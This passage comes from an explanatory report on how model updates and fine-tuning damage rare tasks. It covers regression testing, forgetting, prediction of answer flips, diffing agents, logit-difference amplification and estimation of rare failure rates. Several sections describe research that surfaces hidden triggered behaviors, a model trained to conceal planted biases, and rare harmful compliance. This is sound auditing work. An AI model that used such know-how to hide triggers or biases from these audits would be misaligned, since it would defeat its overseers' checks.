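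Sol's success rate was 3.7 points lower than GPT-5.5's at medium reasoning effort and 4.0 points lower at very high effort. Terra, another GPT-5.6 model, was 8.7 points below GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 6.7 points below at very high effort. Yet Sol had beaten GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests, and the previous update, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, had raised the success rate on the same workflows by 3.0 points.

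Across the four comparisons, Toloka found 123 cases in which a workflow succeeded in at least four of five attempts with the old version but at most one of five with the new, and 30 cases in which the reverse happened. In 69 to 74 of the 123, depending on the review, the model took extra actions or wrote a wrong value. In one of these, it correctly calculated a refund of $662, then paid out $697.

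Five runs are few for judging a single workflow, since even a fall from 4/5 to 1/5 has a p-value of 0.21. The imbalance between 123 and 30 is much harder to explain by chance. Timing is a bigger concern, because Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and acknowledges that it can't rule out a change in the service in between. Toloka also looked for grading errors and found some, such as a timestamp that failed only because it lacked a time zone. Leaving out the affected workflows changed the results by no more than 0.2 points.

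None of these studies sampled rare tasks in actual use, so their results don't show what share of a company's rare tasks an update will break. Sheng and Lu found no signal that predicts regressions across all kinds of task, so a company has to test its own tasks.

### A release decision

The accounting-software company wants to move to a new model version. It writes 40 test cases for each of five tasks and runs every case once on each version, alternating between the two. The last column gives the largest plausible fall in the pass rate, taken as the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. All the figures are invented.

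| Task | Expected loss if it breaks | Old version | New version | p-value | Largest plausible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing emails | $2,755 | 36/40 | 39/40 | 0.36 | 5 points |
| Sorting receipts | $9,900 | 39/40 | 34/40 | 0.11 | 27 points |
| Latvian claims files | $28,500 | 39/40 | 38/40 | 1.00 | 14 points |
| Birthday verses | $25 | 37/40 | 24/40 | 0.001 | 49 points |
| Customs file | $18,020 | 40/40 | 35/40 | 0.055 | 26 points |

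With five tasks, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The birthday verses have the smallest p-value, which is within the first limit. The customs file has the next smallest, 0.055, which is above the second limit, and the other three are also above their limits. If the company relied on this procedure alone, it would delay the release because of the verses and would not flag the customs file.

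For important tasks, it makes more sense to require evidence that the new version is good enough. Casey and colleagues did this when they replaced Claude 3 Haiku at Verint. They rejected Nova Lite and Gemma 3 27B, although both seemed slightly more accurate than the old model, because the 90% intervals still included a loss of nearly five points.

The accounting-software company had decided before testing that on any task with an expected loss above $5,000, it must be able to rule out a fall of more than five points. Receipts, claims files and the customs file all fail that requirement, even though the claims files lost only one run. The company therefore writes 200 new cases for each of the three and runs them on both versions:

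| Task | Old version | New version | Plausible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting receipts | 186/200 | 188/200 | At most 4 points |
| Latvian claims files | 196/200 | 197/200 | At most 3 points |
| Customs file | 199/200 | 176/200 | 7 to 17 points |

Receipts and the customs file had each lost five runs in the first round. The loss on receipts was due to chance, but the customs file has got worse. The company releases the new version for emails, receipts, claims files and verses, and accepts that the verses will be worse. It keeps the customs file on the old snapshot.

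A developer then reads the 24 customs files that failed. In 22 of them, the only mistake is a minus sign in front of the amounts instead of after them. The developer writes a short program that moves the signs to the end and runs another 200 cases through the new version and the program together. This time 198 pass, which rules out a fall of more than about three points. The company moves the customs file to the new version in October, while the old snapshot is still available in case something else goes wrong in January.

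## Which skills fine-tuning damages and whether the losses can be predicted

The accounting-software company found the misplaced minus signs because it had tests for the customs file. A developer who fine-tunes a model would rather know in advance which skills are at risk, including those without tests. Researchers can explain why fine-tuning damages other skills and have measured how much, but predicting which skills it will damage is much harder.

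### How training on one task damages another

The weights that help a language model write customs files also help it with spreadsheets, dates and much else. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how poorly the model predicts the training examples. If none of the examples is a customs file, the loss doesn't measure how well the model writes one, so training can damage that ability by changing weights that the format depends on. Researchers call this kind of damage forgetting.

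The gradient of a task's loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training on a new task moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction to that task's gradient. After one step, the loss on some other task r changes by approximately:

change in loss on r ≈ −η × (g_new · g_r)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, and g_new and g_r are the two tasks' gradients. The dot product multiplies the gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The loss on r also falls if the dot product is positive, but rises if it is negative.

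Suppose a model has only two weights and a developer trains it on emails. The gradient of the loss is (3, 1) for emails and (−2, 1) for customs files, and the learning rate η is 0.01. The dot product of the two gradients is 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so one training step raises the loss on customs files by about 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. The same step lowers the loss on emails by about 0.01 × (3² + 1²) = 0.10, so a developer who measures only the loss on emails sees an improvement.

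The formula works only for small steps. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026), Su and Zhang tested a more elaborate version on models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tracked 64 known facts while training each model on new ones, and counted a fact as forgotten once a wrong answer became more probable than the right one. Their approximation predicted the effects of small changes to the weights with correlations of 0.974 to 0.998, but five predictions of forgetting based on it failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked the approximation on.

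They did better when they tried to identify only the facts that were safe from forgetting. For each fact, they calculated an upper limit on the chance of forgetting and certified the fact if the limit was below 5%. Their full calculation held in all 112 test conditions. A simplified version, which ignored how a fact's sensitivity to the weights changes during training, failed in 14. But the training runs lasted only 40 or 80 steps, and the method covers only facts that somebody has listed.

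### How much fine-tuned models forget

As with other updates, average scores understate the damage from fine-tuning. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on a generated data set lowered its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 46.2% to 39.7%. Accuracy fell by 6.5 points, but 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, about a fifth of those the model had solved before.

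Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted such losses for almost 30 combinations of model and training, using 12 public benchmarks. On multiple-choice tests, a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one looks like forgetting, so they subtracted an estimate of how often that happens:

forgetting by chance = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

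Here k is the number of options. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no item improves, 10% of the items went from right to wrong. Chance accounts for 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, which leaves 8%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

Widely used models mostly showed low to moderate forgetting, with less in larger models. Training models to follow instructions most harmed their performance on questions about culture and general knowledge, while their mathematics improved. Models specialized for programming or mathematics also became worse at following a required format. For example, a programming model might add code to its answer when asked who was president of the United States.

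Losses can be much larger when developers train hard for one task. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that tested GPT-4 in 2023) compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers supplied by someone else, here a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the good ones. The researchers trained each model on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on several others, including mathematics and safety. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement.

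| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
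| | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

After supervised training on arithmetic puzzles, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 in a chat test fell from 41.6% to zero. With a lower learning rate, supervised training did less damage but also taught the model less. The developers of the released models that Harmon and colleagues studied had presumably tuned such settings with care, so a company fine-tuning a model for the first time may do worse.

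Knowledge tests alone would miss part of the damage from fine-tuning. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting after training on legal and medical data and found losses in every group of capabilities it tested, with the largest in robustness and default behaviors.

### Whether rare skills suffer more

Around 2019, researchers studying the compression of image classifiers found that pruning a network (deleting many of its weights) could leave its average accuracy almost unchanged while errors increased most on unusual images. They reported similar effects from quantization.

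The same is plausibly true of further training. According to *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025), common knowledge lasts because similar content keeps reinforcing it, while updates from unrelated content overwrite rare knowledge before it comes up again.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish its weights at each training stage. They fine-tuned it on chemistry texts and measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its earlier instruction training. The less familiar an example had been to the base model, the more the fine-tuned model forgot it. Among examples that the model handled equally well just before the chemistry training, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. Two skills with the same test score before an update can therefore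 degrade by very different amounts.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found contrary evidence when it tested whether a model could match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalog of what genes do, to their identifiers. How often a term appeared in the literature did not predict whether fine-tuning would damage the model's knowledge of it, perhaps because nearly all the terms are obscure. Including a term in the fine-tuning data made damage 90% less likely.

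Neither study sampled tasks that people rarely ask for. Such tasks can still be common in training data. A company writes its year-end sales report only once a year, for example, but the web is full of similar reports. The freight company's customs file is rare in both use and training data, and a provider's fine-tuning data is very unlikely to contain one. It is therefore at higher risk than the sales report, though nobody has measured how much higher.

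### The dispute over KL divergence

A provider can't list every skill its model has, so it would help to have a warning sign that doesn't need a list. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, proposed measuring how far fine-tuning has moved the model's outputs on the new task. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(old ‖ new) = sum over outputs y of p_old(y) × ln(p_old(y) / p_new(y))

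If the old model answers "yes" 90% of the time and the new one 50%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

Researchers took a small network that could recognize pictures of clothing and tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Across training methods, the KL divergence between the original and retrained networks' outputs on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the weights had changed accounted for only 34% to 58%. In the language model Qwen 2.5 3B, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

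Their best evidence comes from changing the training labels. The network could give an even digit the label of any even digit and still be right, so many sets of labels were correct. When they trained it on the correct labels closest to what it already produced, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Keeping KL divergence low therefore seems to cause the reduction in forgetting, at least in the small network.

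Chen and colleagues found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. The correlation across their models, methods and tasks was 0.52, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. They agreed that reinforcement learning causes smaller shifts and smaller losses than supervised training, but KL divergence did not reliably predict which kind of supervised training would cause more forgetting. When they trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own answers to knowledge questions, the KL divergence was 39.3 and the model lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Using a larger model's answers raised the KL divergence to 48.4 but reduced the loss to 28.9 points. Training the same model on its own answers to arithmetic puzzles produced a KL divergence of 796.7 and a loss of 25.3 points. Differences in answer length may explain part of that gap in KL divergence, if the measure is summed over every token.

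Later results are just as mixed. *GFT* (2026) found that supervised training caused the largest shift and the largest losses. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting on one data set but often with less on another, though each comparison had only six data points. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports a clear link between shift and forgetting for evolutionary strategies, but none for reinforcement learning.

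KL divergence is therefore useful for distinguishing harsh from gentle training on the same task, but much less useful for choosing between similar methods. Because it is a single average, even if it predicted total forgetting perfectly, a provider would still need other methods, such as amplifying the difference between two checkpoints, to find out which skill had broken.

### Predicting which answers will break

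Sheng and Lu looked for signals that identify which individual requests an update will break. They tested five updates between open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2 to 2.5, Qwen 2.5 to 3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. They treated a sixth, Llama 2 to 3, separately because the new model was so much stronger. These were real releases, so the old and new models can differ by much more than fine-tuning.

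| Benchmark | Task | Items | Negative flip rate across the five updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice knowledge | 3,000 | 25–29% |
| GPQA | Multiple-choice science | 448 | 29–47% |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic | 1,319 | 3–24% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5,000 | 5–55% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 164 | 10–25% |
| MBPP | Programming | 500 | 10–14% |

The average score rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy on MATH rose by 23.6 points, yet the new version failed 20% of the problems the old one had solved. Each version answered each item only once, so some of the changes from right to wrong were probably luck, especially on the multiple-choice tests.

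They compared seven kinds of signal:

| Signal | Formula | Versions compared | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Highest option probability, or (1/T) × sum of log p(token) over an answer of T tokens | One | All tasks |
| Logit margin | Raw score of the top option − raw score of the second | One | Multiple choice |
| Attention entropy | −log(sum of w²) | One | Multiple choice |
| Output KL | KL(p_old ‖ p_new), the reverse, or a symmetric version | Both | Multiple choice |
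| Likelihood drift | NLL_new(y_old) − NLL_old(y_old), or NLL_old(y_new) − NLL_new(y_new) | Both | Math, code |
| Token KL | KL over the 50 likeliest next tokens, averaged over the answer | Both | Math, code |
| Representation drift | 1 − cos(h_old, h_new) | Both | All tasks |

In these formulas, w is the share of attention the model gives to each earlier token, and h is its internal state in the last layer. NLL(y) is the average negative log probability per token of an answer y, so a high value means the model assigns the answer a low probability. If the new version writes a customs file with an NLL of 0.2 and the same file has an NLL of 0.9 under the old version, the likelihood drift is 0.7, which means the old version was much less likely to write that file.

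A signal is useful only if it adds information beyond the simplest signal, the new version's confidence. In their added-value test, Sheng and Lu used only items that the old version had answered correctly. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to predict negative flips from confidence alone, and another from confidence plus the extra signal. They trained each on four-fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every fifth had been tested. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen flip gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen item that stayed right, which is 0.5 for guessing.

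On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the old version's logit margin and attention entropy rarely improved on it. Confidence was usually enough for school arithmetic too. On MATH, likelihood drift on the new version's answer added 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five updates and almost nothing for the other two. Drift also helped with four of the five updates on MBPP and three on HumanEval, but the HumanEval results are based on only 10 to 17 flips per update. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

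Output KL looked far better on multiple choice, raising the score by 0.13 to 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, but this is hardly a prediction. Output KL mostly measures whether the model's choice changed, and if the old version chose the right option, any change is a negative flip.

Testing only the hardest items wouldn't solve the problem either. On MMLU-Pro, most flips occurred on items where the old version had been unsure, and its low confidence predicted them with scores of 0.74 to 0.84. On HumanEval, the same measure scored only 0.44 to 0.64, close to guessing, so a programming task that the old version handled confidently could break almost as easily as one it barely managed.

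### Sending risky requests back to the old version

In real use, nobody knows beforehand whether the old version would have been right. Without that knowledge, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Scores for some signals that compare versions fell less. For the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, the score for likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76.

Sheng and Lu therefore tried a fallback in which the old version answers the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk. Choosing 10% of requests at random would repair about 10% of the flips.

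| Update and benchmark | Signal comparing versions | Flips repaired | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips repaired using confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | Token KL | 26.7% | −0.3 | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | Likelihood drift | 30.8% | 0.0 | 15.4% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | Token KL | 29.4% | +1.8 | 0.0% |

Falling back to the old version also loses correct answers that only the new version gives. In the Qwen case, a fallback based on token KL repaired 12 of 45 flips but lost about 16 correct answers. The only clear gain was with Gemma, and it came from repairing five flips. Sheng and Lu also picked the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. The company would also have to keep the old version running and process every request with both versions to calculate the signal.

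For a known rare task, a fixed rule is simpler than estimating risk from signals. The accounting-software company's program could already identify customs-file requests, so the company kept sending them to the old snapshot until it had a fix. Signals are worth using mainly for tasks that nobody has listed, and there is still little evidence that they help with those.

### Training methods that reduce the damage

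The most direct remedy is to mix old data into the new. In the two-weight example, training on equal parts of emails and customs files gives an average gradient of (0.5, 1). Its dot product with the customs gradient is zero, so the loss on customs files stays about the same. However, the loss on emails falls more slowly, by 0.025 per step instead of 0.10.

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that including even 1% pretraining data in the fine-tuning mix reduces forgetting of that data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that penalizing KL divergence on the old data works better than ordinary training on it. It also found that a model's limited capacity makes some forgetting unavoidable.

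But general pretraining data may contain nothing like a customs file. The Gene Ontology result suggests adding examples of the rare task itself. The developer should set aside other examples for testing, because a model can reproduce a file it was trained on and still fail on a new one.

Developers can also change where the training answers come from. Chen and colleagues traced reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own current answers. Supervised training caused little or no forgetting when they had the model write fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data and kept only the correct ones. This takes extra computing time and requires a way to check the answers. Merging the weights of the old and new models takes less computing, but Harmon and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably help.

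*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) instead repairs the new model after an update by training a compatibility adapter, a small set of added weights that brings the model's behavior on one task closer to the old model's while keeping most of the improvement. The adapter cut negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tests and by 27% in summarization. The base model needs no retraining, but each task needs a new adapter after each update. For a task that runs once a year, a short program that moves the minus signs takes much less work.

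### What API customers can use

Most of these methods need the model's weights or internal states. Sheng and Lu used open-weight models for that reason. An API customer can calculate confidence and the logit margin if the service returns log probabilities, but many services don't. Measuring likelihood drift also requires one version to score text that the other wrote, so log probabilities for a model's own answers aren't enough. API customers can use KL penalties and compatibility adapters only if the provider offers them. Customers who can still fine-tune through a provider can add examples of their rare tasks to the training data.

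They can also compare the two versions' finished answers, which requires only text. This works best when the old version is nearly always right and there is only one correct output. In the accounting-software company's larger test, the old version got 199 of 200 customs files right and the new one got 176. If their mistakes are independent, the old version would be right in about 96% of disagreements. While the provider still serves both versions, the freight company could run its January ledger through each and have a clerk check every line that differs. This would add one run a year.

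## Searching for changes that no test covers

The freight company can compare two versions' answers because it knows which ledger to send. Nobody can do that for a task that isn't on a list, and every list is incomplete. In the earlier example, interviews and a search of the code found 76 yearly tasks but missed an estimated 24.

Even a complete list of tasks would leave out most of the ways each task can vary. A tool that handles 20 file formats, 30 languages and 12 kinds of document has 7,200 combinations, and testing each one 20 times on each of two model versions would take 288,000 runs.

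Users also depend on details they would never think of as a task. Suppose a program appends each of a model's replies to one long file. This works only because the model ends every reply with a line break. If an update drops the line break, the last line of one reply runs into the first line of the next. Users would not have mentioned the line break in an interview about what to test.

Model diffing can help find untested changes because it looks for differences between two models without a list of tests. Some related methods have the narrower purpose of estimating how often a known request goes wrong. They address the other meaning of "rare failure", which is a request that fails only occasionally.

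### Agents that write their own prompts

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team built an agent (a language model that works in steps and uses tools) to look for differences between two other models. Each investigation by this "diffing agent" follows the same loop:

1. The agent receives a starting prompt, such as a request for hedgehog names, and instructions to explore well beyond it.
2. It sends prompts of its own to both models and can request up to five answers at a time from each.
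3. If it sees a pattern, it writes a hypothesis that specifies what differs and when.
4. It tries the hypothesis on new prompts, including some that might disprove it.
5. After at most ten turns, it reports a difference with the evidence, or reports that it found none.

The agent sees the models' answers but not their reasoning. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless the evidence of a difference is significant at the 5% level. With only five answers from each model on a single prompt, a fall from five good answers to one just reaches that level (p = 0.048), but a fall to two doesn't (p = 0.17). To detect a less severe break, the agent has to find the same pattern on several prompts.

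The team ran 50 investigations on each pair of models, using 50 starting prompts that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to cover the range of things people ask for. This produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini picked the three most interesting for each pair. Some of them involve details that a program or a customer could easily rely on:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with a line break, even when the prompt told it not to. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite didn't, so switching to it would break the program that collects replies in one file.
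- Gemini 2.5 Flash treated a line break in a short piece of Python code as a space. This flattened two lines into one and hid a missing indent, so the model reported no error. Gemini 3 Flash found the error.
- Gemini 3 Pro often put emojis in enthusiastic scripts meant for reading aloud, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used only capitals and exclamation marks.
- Gemini 3 Flash's stories about brave people in various professions always had male heroes, many of them named Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both.

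A difference between versions isn't necessarily a regression. The flattened code was a fault in the older model that the newer one fixed. The findings held up when the team spot-checked them, but a company should still test each one many times on both versions before acting on it.

When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. The team expects that adding a second agent that only checks the first one's hypotheses would reduce these false alarms further.

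### What the agent misses

The agent was better at finding what had changed than when the change appeared. To measure this, the team gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, but only if the prompt met a condition called the trigger. The agent could earn 0.5 points for identifying the trigger and 0.5 for the behavior, with half marks for a version that was too narrow. These are five of the team's example results:

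| Trigger | Starting prompts that met it | Hidden behavior | Score for trigger | Score for behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt under 30 words | 50 of 50 | Replies in French | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt in English | 50 of 50 | Uses British English | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Prompt has words in quotation marks | 6 of 50 | Never uses the letter "e" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Prompt mentions an animal | 4 of 50 | Changes how it indents Python code | 0 | 0.5 |
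| Prompt has spelling errors | 0 of 50 | Uses British English | 0 | 0 |

In the animal example, the agent noticed the different indentation but not its connection with animals. In the spelling example, it reported only that one model called itself Gemini and the other didn't. The five examples fit the expectation that the agent has trouble with triggers that its starting prompts don't contain, but they are too few to establish a trend, especially since the behaviors also differ in how easy they are to spot.

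Prompts that resemble ordinary traffic are likely to miss rare tasks. If 50 investigations tried a total of 500 different prompts of this kind, there would be only a 5% chance that any prompt belonged to a task that makes up one in 10,000 requests.

A company can improve those odds by choosing the starting prompts. The accounting-software company could write one for each unusual file type, language and yearly deadline in its records for the agent to explore from. An agent that starts from a request for an obscure ledger format is much more likely to try negative amounts than one that starts from a prompt about hedgehog names. Google DeepMind tried only general prompts, so it is uncertain how much this would help.

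It also helps to search for changes while the provider still serves the old version, so that an agent can question both models. The team compared the diffing agent with a similar agent that could question only one model. The agent with access to both almost always did better on subtle changes, such as answers that were 10% longer.

### Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts

A simpler approach is to send the same prompts to both versions and have a model summarize the differences. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, did this with 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots. One model described how each pair of answers differed. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model turned each group into a single claim, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model then checked each claim on 500 other prompts,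 which gave two measures:

frequency = prompts where the claim applies to one version / all prompts

accuracy = prompts where it applies to the version named in the claim / prompts where it applies to one version

The method found an undocumented increase in tables between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a later preview. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with mathematical notation in LaTeX (a typesetting language) also rose, from 5.2% to 11.1%.

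Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that passes both versions' answers through a third model and compares which of its internal features they activate. The same change showed up as more use of the pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in Markdown. That description is less helpful to most readers, but it could be more useful for a niche file format, where the program that reads the file depends on exact characters.

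A fixed set of prompts is easy to reuse after every update and shows how common a change is. However, it can reveal only the changes its prompts bring out, whereas an agent can follow up a clue with new prompts. A rare task will probably not appear among 1,000 random prompts, and if it appears only once, it is unlikely to form its own group. The company should therefore use the stratified samples from its search for rare tasks instead of general conversations.

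Both teams also tested a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman. None of their methods found that assumption. Few of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal it, and even those rarely did. But both teams found other changes. The model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, and Google DeepMind's agent reported that the model left out Markdown formatting even when the prompt asked for it. For a company looking for regressions, these side effects matter more than the intended change.

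### Amplifying the difference between two versions

An update may make a fault only slightly more likely, so that even the right prompt seldom shows it. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in August 2025, Aranguri and McGrath exaggerate the effect of the update until the fault becomes common. Other researchers call this logit difference amplification. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each token, the method calculates:

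amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

The method picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. A larger α exaggerates the update more, but if α is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

Suppose the next entry in the customs file is a credit of $120, so the next token should be a digit, with the minus sign coming later. In the old version, the digit scores 8 points higher than the minus sign, and the model wrongly writes the minus sign first about once in 3,000 tries. In the new version, the lead is only 5 points, and the model makes this mistake about once in 150 tries. With α = 1, the lead shrinks to 5 + (5 − 8) = 2 points, and the mistake occurs about once in 8 tries.

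In one experiment, Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. Only one answer in 10,000 was harmful, but amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, or about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

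Developers can also use amplification before training has finished. A small OLMo model always refused a certain harmful request before one stage of training, but complied once in 100 tries after it. When 5% of that stage was complete, the unamplified model still refused in all 50,000 tries, but the amplified version complied once in 25.

Amplification can sometimes reveal a behavior without the prompt that normally triggers it. One test model repeated a hateful phrase whenever a secret word appeared in the prompt. On random prompts without that word, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and amplification raised this to one in 50. But if the new version misplaces the minus sign only when it writes the customs format, amplification can't reveal the error unless a tester asks for that format.

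Goodfire warns that amplification can find behaviors but can't measure how common they are, because it makes them more frequent. Users of the new version would therefore never see the 12% error rate in the customs example.

### Looking for changes in ordinary text

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses the same differences between logits but doesn't generate text. Both models process ordinary documents, and at each position the method lists the tokens whose logits have risen most. It then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often. The recommended settings are 1,000 documents, the first 30 positions in each, and the top 100 tokens at each position.

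They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to have 52 biases, and then trained further to hide them. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. For example, "chocolate" ranked near the top, and one bias was a preference for adding chocolate to recipes even where it didn't belong.

The results depended on which documents the models read. One bias, a preference for color words, applied only to answers in Spanish, and Kocher and colleagues found color words when the models read Spanish or multilingual text. School arithmetic problems revealed another bias, about writing probabilities as odds. A provider worried about accounting formats should therefore have both versions of its model read ledgers and tax forms. It doesn't need to know the correct answers or write a grader.

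The method lists the tokens that an update favors. To look for lost behaviors, a tester could also list the tokens whose scores have fallen most. Either list gives only clues, and somebody still has to work out which tasks they point to.

This method and amplification need the logits or full token probabilities of both models, which few API customers can get. The models must also split text into the same tokens, so the methods don't directly work for a switch from one company's model to another's. An Anthropic Fellows project has extended model diffing to models with different architectures.

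### Measuring a failure that is too rare to count

Sometimes a company knows which failure it fears and which request could cause it, but the failure is too rare to measure by counting. If a model makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 tries, a test with 2,000 runs will almost certainly miss it. Even if an update made the mistake ten times as common, the same test would probably still miss it.

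In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) use a three-step method to estimate how often a fine-tuned model fails in a rare way. They measure the failure where it is common and use that to estimate its rate where it is rare. In their main example, they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret values and always takes the same time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

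**Amplify.** The fine-tuning had made this failure rarer, so they reversed its effect:

log p_α = log p_base + α × (log p_base − log p_tuned) + constant

Here p is the probability of a token, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Positive values push the model further from the fine-tuning, which makes the failure more common. If an update had made a failure more common, a tester would push in the direction of the update instead.

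The **Locate** step finds a value of α that produces plenty of failures without making nearly every answer fail. It generates small batches of answers at increasing values of α and measures the KL divergence from the base model, which roughly indicates the failure rate without grading any answers. It then selects the highest α at which the logarithm of the estimated failure rate still rises in a straight line, which was 4.5 in the example.

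**Estimate.** They then generate 1,024 new answers at that α and grade them all. In the example, 124 answers failed, or 12%. For each failed answer, they calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability rises with α. The average of these figures is the slope s, and the failure rate at any other value β is approximately:

P(β) = P(α) × e^((β − α) × s)

If the slope were 1.5 (an invented figure), the base model's failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−6.75), or about 1 in 7,000. The fine-tuned model's would be 0.12 × e^(−8.25), or about 1 in 32,000.

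Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000, where a direct count can take hundreds of thousands of runs. Each case needed 1,024 graded runs and, on average, another 1,700 to 2,600 ungraded ones. On longer programs, the worst estimates were about eight times too low and five times too high. All the tests used one model and short pieces of code, so the method may be less accurate for long documents or updates that change many things at once.

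Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling instead. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If a harmful answer has a probability of 0.02 under the altered model and 0.0002 under the original, it counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this method, Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. Its estimates can be badly wrong if the altered model makes different mistakes from the original. When Reichherzer and colleagues applied similar weights to their own amplified answers, one estimate was almost 80 times too low, while ALE's estimate from the same answers was only 31% too high.

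Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. A rate measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate for users who word the request differently.

ALE and importance sampling can't find a broken rare task, because the tester has to supply the request and a way to recognize the failure. They are also more precise than the freight company needs. With one filing a year, a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $20,000 mistake costs it an average of 20 cents a year. But if hospitals sent a model a million requests a year about drug doses, the same failure rate would mean about ten wrong doses a year.

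### Forecasting the worst request from a small sample

The forecasts by Jones and colleagues, which extrapolate from the ten worst requests in a small test set, cover many requests at once. To make one, the researchers convert each request's failure rate p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

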